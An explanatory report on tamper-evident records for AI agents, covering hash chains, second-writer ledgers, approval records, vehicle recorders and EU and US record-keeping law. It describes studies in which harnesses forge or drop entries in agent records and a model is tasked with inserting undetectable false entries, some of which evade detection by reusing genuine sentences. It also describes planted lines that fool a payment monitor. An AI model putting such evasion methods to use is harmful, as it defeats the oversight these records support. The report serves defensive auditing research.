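Many companies would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping service or a public transparency log simpler and cheaper. A blockchain is more useful when the companies haven't agreed on whom to trust. The researchers didn't test these alternatives, so their results show what anchoring adds to a hash chain but not that a blockchain is the best anchor.

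An anchor also preserves only a 32-byte value. If the operator loses or withholds the events, the anchor proves that a log existed but doesn't reveal what was in it.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

People may have a legal right to have their data erased, which can conflict with keeping a permanent log. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore keeps only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool's name, in the chain. It can encrypt the full content of each event with a separate key and store the encrypted content elsewhere. An auditor investigating three events can receive the keys to those events without gaining access to the content of others. To erase an event's content, the operator destroys its key, which leaves the chain intact.

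The recorder calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and each batch key from one master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the operator can calculate the event's key again. Likewise, the operator can recalculate the batch key while the master secret exists. To erase one payment for good, the operator would have to protect everything else with new keys and then destroy the master secret. Giving each event an independent random key would avoid this, but the operator would have to store many more keys.

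Even then, the hash of the erased content remains in the chain. Someone who knows the rest of the content could use the hash to guess the account number. The hashes in Sharif's draft and the hashed values in halo-record have the same weakness.

The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, then deleting the number along with the content. But then nobody can use the hash to check a surviving copy. If Alder Foods erased Birch Mail's summary and the random number, nobody could use Alder's log to check whether Birch's copy was genuine.

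Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, on whether the remaining details can be linked to a person, and on how long the operator keeps them. Other laws may require the operator to keep some records for a minimum period.

### A valid seal on a false record

The Agent Flight Recorder protects events that reach it, but its designers say they don't promise that every event will. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false record. They added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs, they made the harness leave out a reply from the model. In another 14, they made it add a statement, never written by the model, that every test had passed. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

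They also had language models audit 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and cite the source code for each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that kept such a record. People reviewed only the disputed verdict. Most of the frameworks are for coding, so the result may not hold for commercial business agents.

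Records can also be wrong without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, it rejects the reply, prompts the model again and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing, leaving 19 of the 28 records incomplete. Of the 365 unaltered records that Dai and colleagues checked, 33 would have misled a reader. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had logged the same runs separately.

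### What careful readers notice

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a reader could spot a false record. Five agents attempted 14 programming tasks, eight of which recreated failures from real systems. Three language models and a panel of volunteers read the resulting records.

With a record, the models identified the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. Each model also had to quote the passages it relied on and say whether they came from anything besides the agent's own words. A program then checked who had written each passage. The models overstated the share that came from sources other than the agent by 18 to 55 percentage points.

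For 115 records, the researchers also made a copy in which they removed, rewrote or invented one entry. They first checked that a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copies when it saw both versions side by side. Readers then saw one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
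| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Sonnet was the best reader overall, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two out of five genuine records. A stronger model might do better, but it would face the same problem as a judge who reads only the payment agent's log. If a harness cleanly removes a reply, the record may contain no sign of the removal.

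### A second record of the same run

Dai and colleagues' solution is a *second writer*, a process that records the run independently of the harness. It works like this:

1. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a separate program, which stores every request and reply.
2. Another program logs every process that the agent starts and every file it changes.
3. Both write to a hash-chained *ledger* that the harness cannot alter, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.
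4. After the run, code splits the ledger and the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
5. The code compares the units in both directions.

If L is the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record, the two comparisons are:

omitted = L \ R  
added = R \ L

The backslash means "in the first set but not the second". Both comparisons are necessary because each misses what the other finds. Suppose the payment agent's harness had written a false record:

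| Unit | In the ledger | In the harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: "This account is new" | Yes | No | Omitted |
| Tool call: request approval | Yes | Yes | None |
| Model: "The supplier confirmed by telephone" | No | Yes | Added |
| Tool call: transfer $48,000 | Yes | Yes | None |

If the harness had instead changed "new" to "known" in the model's text, the original wording would count as omitted and the replacement as added.

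Some differences have legitimate causes, such as a harness writing an error message into its own record. Each record format therefore needs a short list of exemptions. It also needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split the record into units. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines. The program between harness and model adds about a millisecond to each call. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much space as the record, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it stored repeated copies.

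### How many alterations the comparison found

The most reliable test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, for which Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. They later applied the same rules to two more agents. An earlier test used 115 records that the researchers had not used to write the rules for splitting records into units. In all three, the software read one record at a time, as an auditor would:

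| Alterations found | Earlier test, five agents | GPT-5.5, three agents | GPT-5.5, two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entries | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 | 21 of 23 |
| Rewritten entries | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 | 10 of 12 |
| Omitted entries | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 | 21 of 21 |
| Total | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 | 52 of 56 |
| False alarms on unaltered records | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the earlier test understates the false alarm rate, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. The software would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records (32%) with only the exemptions they had named beforehand. Most of these alarms arose because a harness often records a final tool output at the end of a run but never sends it back to the model, so the model traffic in the ledger doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted this for one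 agent and later extended the exemption to two others.

The later runs don't have this problem. The false-alarm figures count only entries that the harness seemed to have added. The software also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. The rules flagged every record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a run on a different task, so they were not too loose to find anything. Zero false alarms in 140 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Five of the omissions in the right-hand column count only because the researchers corrected how their scoring program read one agent's files.

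Because final tool outputs are exempt, the comparison can miss changes to them. The only rewrite the software missed in the 84 runs changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output. In the invoice case, that output might well be the bank's "accepted, reference 77120". If the harness altered it and never called the model again, the comparison would miss the change, and the company would need the bank's own record.

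### Attempts to fool the second writer

Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being detected. The software caught all 65 entries with new text. It missed the other 35, which reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A payment agent's harness could try copying an approval from an earlier payment in the same way. A stricter version of the software, which generally lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one agent.

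A harness can also pass the same false information to both the model and the ledger. The researchers tested this by changing the result of a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The stored model traffic contained the false result, but the process log also contained an exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the change was made, and there were no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

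If the operator controls the ledger, it can rewrite that too. The model provider may have its own copy of every call, which the operator can't change. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. For the two agents they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Without these copies, an auditor has to assume that the operator is honest, even when a customer disputes its account.

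### Records that exist but don't answer the question

A record can be complete and genuine and still lack what an investigator needs. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term *container fallacy* for the assumption that a log or trace is sufficient for an audit merely because it exists. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measures the effect of this assumption using 64 synthetic cases with eight types of record, including workflow traces, hash-chained logs and signed delegation tokens. Eight cases had all the evidence needed to establish facts such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. The other 56 had planted gaps or contradictions.

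A rule that accepted a case whenever a trace existed was wrong in 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. A rule that looked for a hash-chained log, signed record or similar ledger was wrong in 32, or 50%. Checking only that a record had a valid format did no better than looking for a trace. All three rules were wrong in every case where delegation evidence was missing, as it is from the payment agent's log.

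The percentages depend on the mix of cases Solozobov chose and do not estimate how often real audits fail. Seven-eighths of the cases had defects, so a rule that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. Solozobov also wrote the cases, the answer key and a more detailed scoring program, which never accepted a defective case but was right in only 56% of its judgements on individual questions. Two stricter conventional checks, a checklist of four document types and a set of format-specific validators, also accepted only the eight complete cases. The benchmark therefore shows that the crudest checks are inadequate, but not that an auditor needs Solozobov's method.

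### What several agents would require

Each Hearsay run involved a single agent working on code for at most seven minutes, so none included a handoff between agents. To cover the invoice case, a second writer would have to record the messages between agents as well as each agent's calls to its model. Every entry would need to identify the running copy of the agent, and the receiver's entry would need to include the hash of the sender's entry.

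This would also fill a gap in the existing comparison. The ledger stores the full prompt that reaches the model, but the software that looks for added entries doesn't check prompts, because the harness writes them and there is no independent record to compare them with. When one agent hands a task to another, the sender's message provides that record. In version C, where the harness cuts the telephone rule from the sub-agent's prompt, the rule would appear in the orchestrator's message but not in the prompt.

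In version A, the comparison would find no mismatch, because every record would correctly show that the sub-agent received the rule and wrote a summary without it. The ledger would help an investigator find the omission afterwards, but detecting it in time would still require checking the summary's content, for example against the conditions in a requirement manifest.

The second writer would also have to cover shared files and stores like those in the AI Village and the Hugging Face incident. Dai and colleagues could block every other route in the GPT-5.5 runs because their agents needed to reach only the model. A payment agent also needs to reach the bank, the mail server and other agents, and information could bypass the ledger through any of these connections.

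Handoffs between companies are harder to record in a single ledger. *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, notes that each administrator can observe only their own machines and may not want to share information with a competitor. Alder and Birch would therefore each need their own ledger. They could exchange signed fingerprints after every handoff and disclose individual entries only in a dispute, using Merkle proofs to show that the entries belonged to the original ledger.

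False alarms would also add up in a large investigation. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If the true false-alarm rate were 3% per record, investigating that many agents would produce around 36 false accusations of tampering, and someone would have to examine each one before relying on the rest of the evidence.

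## Handoffs between machines and people: automated driving and agent approvals

Two of the six handoffs in the invoice case involve a person. The first is the manager's original request, which is the authorisation that signed delegation chains are meant to preserve. Later, the payment agent asks the manager to approve the transfer. Software can record that question and the manager's click in response, but not what the manager noticed or understood.

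Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h. The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver doesn't have to drive but must be ready to take over when the system requests it.

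Each of these cars must have a recorder that shows how control passed between the system and the driver. The system may switch on only if the recorder is working. If the recorder fails during a trip, the system must immediately tell the driver to take over. The Delegation Receipt Protocol applies a similar rule to agents.

### What the car has to record

| Kind of event | What the recorder must store |
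|---|---|
| Switching on | Activation |
| Switching off | Use of the off switch; override by steering; override by accelerating or braking while holding the wheel |
| Takeover request | The request and its cause: a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event such as roadworks, an unavailable driver, an empty seat or unbuckled belt, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
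| Driver input | Any case where the system reduced or ignored it |
| Emergencies | Start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which the car stops by itself; severe failures of the system or the vehicle |
| Collisions | A detected collision; the signal that triggers the car's separate crash recorder |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of a deliberate lane crossing |

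The recorder can skip some routine lane changes if no emergency or collision follows within 30 seconds. Each entry contains the event, its cause, the date and the time to the second, with a permitted error of one second. Several entries can share a timestamp, but their order must remain clear. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity, but the manufacturer must document the capacity. When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries first. According to a footnote, regulators were considering a figure of 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable without the car's main power supply.

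The rule on manipulation is vague. It requires "adequate protection", such as an anti-tampering design, but no hash chain, signature or copy outside the car. The manufacturer demonstrates compliance to an independent testing body, which inspects the recorder as part of a wider review of the system's safety. The regulation also requires track and road tests of driving behaviour and warnings, but for the recorder it mentions only this inspection.

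Regulators have amended the text four times since. Judging by the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, only the first changed what the recorder stores, and it only clarified when a lane change counts as abandoned.

### A takeover that ends in a collision

If a car reaches unexpected roadworks and the driver doesn't react to the takeover request, the regulation requires the warning to become more insistent within 4 seconds. It also normally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds before beginning to stop by itself.

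| Time | What happens | Recorder entry |
|---|---|---|
| 17:20:00 | The system requests a takeover | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 17:20:04 | The driver hasn't responded, so the seat vibrates | None required |
| 17:20:10 | The car begins to stop by itself | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 17:20:12 | The driver grabs the wheel and steers | Deactivation, steering override |
| 17:20:13 | The car hits a barrier | Detected collision; crash recorder triggered |

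This record shows that the system drove until 17:20:12 and that the driver had control at impact. It also shows that the driver took about 12 seconds to respond.

The record is less informative about the last second. The recorder stores times in whole seconds, so even with a perfect clock, the override and the collision could have been anywhere from almost zero to almost two seconds apart. At 80 km/h, a car covers up to 44 metres in that time. The driver may have steered into the barrier, or grabbed the wheel when the crash was already unavoidable. The crash recorder, if the car has one, might help show which happened.

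The record also doesn't show whether the driver was attentive. The system has to look for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. The record has no entry for an unavailable driver before 17:20:00, so the system presumably found those signs. But a driver watching a film would also blink, and the regulation provides for such activities by requiring the car's own displays to suspend them when a takeover request begins.

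During a takeover request, a driver can end automated driving just by taking hold of the wheel, if the system confirms they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. This is how a handover should go, but the recorder's list of reasons for deactivation has no entry for it, though one would be easy to add.

Part of the explanation may be that regulators intended the recorder mainly to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, not to assign blame. They agreed on this purpose, according to a 2022 meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, though others could use the data to decide liability.

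Newer rules may provide more evidence. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, listed as draft Regulation No. 185 in a United Nations notice (2026), isn't in force yet. According to the notice, countries have six months to object, until at least late January 2027.

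An April proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the new recorder to store images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after. Regulators changed the recording rules again before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the adopted text may differ. If the collision in the timeline were the only trigger, the images would begin at 17:20:06 and would show the barrier, but not what the car had encountered when it issued the takeover request.

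### What an approval record needs

When a driver takes over, the important question is usually who had control and when, whereas for a person approving an agent's action it is what they agreed to. An *approval record* is the stored account of a person's decision to let an agent proceed, so it has to include what was on the screen when they decided.

TechTarget, a publisher of business technology news, similarly distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that someone approved something, from a "decision trail", which also shows what the reviewer saw and what they accepted, changed or questioned. Its main example is hiring. A recruiter may make the final decision but base it on a summary and score that software produced from an interview the recruiter never watched.

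For the manager's approval in the invoice case, a full record might look like this. The time of opening and the fingerprint are invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who decided | Finance manager, logged in personally |
| What the screen showed | The supplier's name and "$48,000", with a stored copy of the screen |
| What it left out | Invoice number 3318; account ending 9035 |
| Exact action | Transfer order for $48,000.00 to account ending 9035, fingerprint 6ea1 |
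| Time available | Requested 09:41:12; opened 09:46:24; no deadline |
| Decision | Approved at 09:46:30, without changes |
| Use | One payment allowed; one made, bank reference 77120 |

Ordinary code could fill in the third row by comparing the transfer order with the text on the screen, but it could list only details that the payment agent had. An investigator would therefore need the records of earlier handoffs and the supplier's file to see that the screen should also have mentioned the telephone rule and the change of account.

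The payment agent's log suggests that the manager considered the request for more than five minutes, but the full record shows that the manager spent six seconds on it. Without a record of when the manager opened the request, nobody could tell a careful decision from a quick click after a meeting.

The record should also show what happens if nobody answers. A car whose driver ignores the takeover request eventually stops. For a payment agent, the equivalent would be to hold the payment, and an investigator should be able to check that the agent never treated a missing reply as approval.

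### Old agent logs with almost no approvals

An automated monitor can use approvals only if the log contains them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that shows what happens when they are missing. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against rules about their history. The runs came mainly from AgentDojo and STAC, two public collections of attacks on agents.

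The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring an approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside. The rule for deletion and other destructive actions is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The square means "at every point in the log", ∀a means "for every action a", and the diamond means "at some earlier point". So every destructive action needs an earlier approval.

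The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3%. With so few harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%. In banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

This was largely because the logs contained almost no explicit approvals. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs had one, and only 6 of the 483 STAC attacks did. Without approvals, a rule that requires one before each payment flags every payment, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would have done the same.

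None of the logs had timestamps either, so the researchers couldn't test rules with time limits on real runs. Instead, they wrote their own logs to show that MonPoly could accept a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and reject the same export after 48 hours. The missing timestamps didn't contribute to the 29.3%, because the five rules accept an approval from any earlier point in a run, and the logs preserved the order of events.

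Better logging alone would not have produced the missing approvals. An AgentDojo run contains a single message from the user, who never gets a chance to respond to a proposed action. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must get confirmation before changing anything:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
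| Average user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs where the user gave permission before the action in question | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Even in τ-bench, where an agent changed something in 88.7% of runs, about four in ten of those runs had no recognisable permission beforehand. Either the agents failed to ask or the search for permission phrases missed some answers. All of these collections are research material, so the study doesn't show how often companies log approvals in real use.

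One STAC attack shows why an approval record has to identify a person. The agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deleted the data. The monitor counted the first call as an approval and raised no alarm, although a tool's name doesn't prove that anybody agreed.

The researchers also tried a narrower rule for payments that flags a transfer only if the recipient never appeared in earlier account data. In banking runs, this reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The rule would have flagged the $48,000 transfer, because account 9035 appeared only in the fraudster's email. An approval screen could use the same check to warn the manager about a new account.

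A fraudster could try to disable that warning. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an entry from the account data, 94% of the flagged banking runs passed as payments to known recipients. They fixed this by trusting a recipient only if it appeared in the results of a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection didn't get worse. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still succeed.

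### One approval and two payments

Even a genuine, well-informed approval can cause trouble if an agent uses it twice. Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records count how often an agent has used each approval, a feature that draws on *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

Many systems turn an approval into a single-use token, a code that the agent spends when it acts. Suppose the manager approves one payment and the bank makes it, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, so it asks for authorisation again. The software knows that the first token is spent, but not that a new token would rest on the same approval:

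| Step | Single-use tokens only | Count stored with the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approves one payment | Software issues token 1 | Software creates a record with one permitted use |
| The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | Token 1 is spent | The record shows a payment under way, with key 4f2b |
| The agent asks again | Software issues token 2 | Software returns the same record and key |
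| The agent sends the order again | The bank pays another $48,000 | The bank recognises 4f2b and returns the first result |

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request when the outcome of an action is uncertain, using three families of models and 282 high-risk actions. In 10,152 runs, the agents made 4,036 equivalent repeat requests, a rate of 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. Something had already gone wrong in these runs, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

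With single-use tokens, the software issued a new token for every one of the 4,036 requests. The researchers' own system, CapLease, issued none. It defines an approval as

α = (σ, e, b)

where σ identifies the user, the exact action and its target, e is the user's confirmation of what the screen displayed, and b is the number of permitted uses. The software keeps only one record for each combination of σ and e, however many tokens or agents are involved. If an agent delegates the action, the sub-agent draws on the same allowance.

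A second design, which kept the same information on a central server, worked equally well. The protection therefore comes from storing the count somewhere that survives retries and crashes, not from CapLease's format. The protection also depends on the receiving system. When Xu and colleagues used a receiver that ignored the key, a crash at the wrong moment still led to duplicate actions, so the company would need a bank that recognises repeated orders.

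Recording the exact action also helps prevent an agent from changing the details later. In 282 test workflows, a control that checked only the agent's initial authority allowed such changes every time, while CapLease blocked them all. In the invoice case, this would stop an agent from getting approval for one account and then paying another. It would not have stopped the fraud, because account 9035 was already in the transfer order when the manager clicked.

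The software must also recognise when two requests describe the same action. Special rules for each tool cut the share of equivalent requests that passed as new ones from 13.9% to 0.9%. Wrong labels are more dangerous. When the researchers marked actions with real effects as read-only, 97% of their security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

### When an approval shifts the blame

Approval records can protect the wrong party. The company that designed the payment agent's approval screen could use the log line "finance manager: approve" to blame the manager, who had no way of seeing that the account had changed. The car's recorder creates a similar risk, because a driver who grabs the wheel a second before a crash is officially in control when it happens. TechTarget warns that human oversight can become a "rubber stamp" if reviewers don't understand the evidence behind a recommendation.

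The best reply is that a record of what the person could see exposes this. In the invoice case, the stored screen is evidence against whoever designed it at least as much as against the manager. Leaving approvals out of the log would not protect the manager, because the company could still claim that someone had checked the payment.

But this reply works only if the record covers more than what was on the screen. A company worried about blame could show the manager everything: the email, the supplier's file, the payment policy and 30 pages of earlier messages. The record would show that nothing was missing, and the manager would look more culpable. To judge whether the manager had a real chance to notice the problem, an investigator would also need to know how prominent the account number was, how long the manager had, how many other requests were waiting and whether refusing was a practical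 option.

The company could test this by occasionally inserting a payment it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard that stops the money from leaving. If experienced managers approve most of these payments, the approval step offers little protection, and a manager's approval of a wrong payment on that screen is weak evidence of negligence.

If the company controls both the screen and the log, it should also send the manager a signed copy when the decision is made, so that nobody can later swap the stored image without being noticed.

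Even a complete and authentic record isn't enough to determine how much responsibility the manager should bear. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish finding the technical cause of a failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility. They cite a mathematical analysis which found that no rule for assigning responsibility in a team of people and agents can meet four basic requirements at once when the team is autonomous enough and its members' actions feed back on each other. According to the analysis, restricting the agents' autonomy can remove that limit, but more auditing doesn't. The payment agent, for example, could be barred from making any transfer to a new account until someone other than the approver had recorded the telephone call.

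## Record-keeping law: the EU AI Act and the US securities audit trail

The company that designs an approval screen usually also decides what to log, but two bodies of law require certain records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from certain AI systems. US securities rules require brokers and exchanges to report the orders they pass to each other and, unlike the AI Act, make both sides of a handoff report it.

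### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or their safety components. The others are used in listed areas, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Paying suppliers is not one of the areas it names, so the Act probably would not have required a log of the $48,000 payment.

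Three articles of the EU AI Act divide record-keeping duties for high-risk systems between the *provider*, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. These definitions come from AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
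| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the law doesn't specify what data to record.

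The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. These systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. This is the only part of Article 12 that requires a record of a person's role in a decision, and it does not require a record of what that person saw.

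Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the same rule for deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

Each company chooses how long to keep its logs, so the record of a delegation chain may be complete only until the first company deletes its part. If a provider keeps its logs for two years and the deployer deletes its own after six months, an investigator who arrives in the eighth month will find only the provider's logs. None of the three articles requires a hash chain, a signature or a copy outside the company.

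### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Legal 500 points out that the new dates won't move automatically if the standards are late again.

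Many systems will be exempt for longer. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A provider that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it, unchanged, without the logging that Article 12 requires. If the provider later replaced the underlying language model, it would have to decide whether this was a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

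The logging rules for some products may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection. It may limit several of the AI Act's duties for those products, including the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19.

### A job application that passes through three companies

The invoice case falls outside the areas the Act lists, so a recruitment example is a better test of the Act. Suppose Alder Foods screens job applicants with a system it bought from Cedar Hiring. Cedar's orchestrator sends each application to Birch Mail's agent to be summarised. Birch's agent sends applications in other languages to a translation agent run by Dale Languages.

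An applicant mentions a forklift licence. The summary that reaches Cedar leaves it out, Cedar's system gives the applicant a low score, and Alder rejects them. Cedar's log would be the same whether Dale left the licence out of the translation or Birch left it out of the summary.

Once the rules apply, the four companies have these duties:

| Company | Position under the Act | Logging duty |
|---|---|---|
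| Alder | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control |
| Cedar | Provider | Build in logging; keep the logs under its control |
| Birch | Supplier to Cedar | None of its own, unless its agent is also high-risk |
| Dale | Supplier to Birch | None of its own, unless its agent is also high-risk |

Cedar arguably has to record its handoff with Birch. A summary that omits qualifications can cause wrongful rejections, and Cedar could hardly identify that risk from its logs unless they showed what it sent to Birch and what Birch returned. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also supports this reading, since it includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But the reading depends on general wording, and Cedar could reply that the scores and dates are enough.

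The reading also doesn't cover the handoff between Birch and Dale, where the licence may have disappeared. Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control, and neither Cedar nor Alder controls Birch's servers. The three articles don't require the companies to use a shared identifier, so even if all four kept logs, an investigator might have to match them by time and content. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft would require high-risk systems to record every delegation, but the Act has no such requirement.

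Cedar could close the gap by contract. The amended Article 25(4) requires a provider and any third party whose AI system, tools or services form part of a high-risk system to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply, and breaching this duty can now bring a fine. Cedar could use the agreement to make Birch log its handoffs and return Cedar's identifier with each summary. Cedar doesn't have to include these terms, because the agreement need only cover what the Act requires of Cedar.

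The agreement might also fail to cover Dale. The wording seems broad enough to include a supplier's supplier, but Cedar can't make an agreement with a company it doesn't know about. Srinivasan warns in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that a deployer may not know which agents did part of its work, because one agent can choose another while the job is running. The duty to make an agreement also doesn't apply if Dale offers its translation tool to the public under a free and open-source licence.

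Birch's marketing could give it duties of its own. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications. Birch would then have to build in logging and keep its logs, though it still wouldn't have to link them to Cedar's.

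The incident-reporting rules could leave Birch and Dale uninformed. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't require the deployer to tell other suppliers, so Birch might delete the relevant log as a matter of routine before anyone asked for it.

The Commission's AI Office can now order a company to keep all data needed to check compliance, which could prevent such deletions. This power covers only systems the Office supervises directly, mainly those developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model. An order also can't recover a handoff that nobody recorded.

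### Guidance that does not yet cover handoffs

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), neither the EU AI Act nor its supporting draft technical standards treat "AI agent" as a legal category, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. The July 2026 amendment does mention "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the technologies a testing body is qualified to assess.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend the high-risk classification to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. If regulators treated the whole recruitment chain as one system, Cedar would find it harder to argue that it only had to log activity on its own servers.

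But the draft isn't binding, and it covers only classification. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and separate ones on how responsibility is divided along a supply chain. The amended Act also directs the Commission to issue guidance on Articles 12, 25 and 26. That guidance could state that logs must include what a system sends to and receives from other companies' agents, and an identifier that both sides keep.

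### How US regulators trace a share order

US share orders also pass through several companies, and regulators need to reconstruct who sent what to whom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613 in 2012, two years after the "flash crash", in which share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The rule required the stock exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, to create a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

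When one broker routes an order to another, both must report it. Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 500 shares of a company with the symbol XYZ, and A passes the order to broker B. With invented values, the two reports would include:

| | A's report of sending | B's report of receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:02.118 | 10:15:02.121 |
| Sender | Broker A | Broker A |
| Receiver | Broker B | Broker B |
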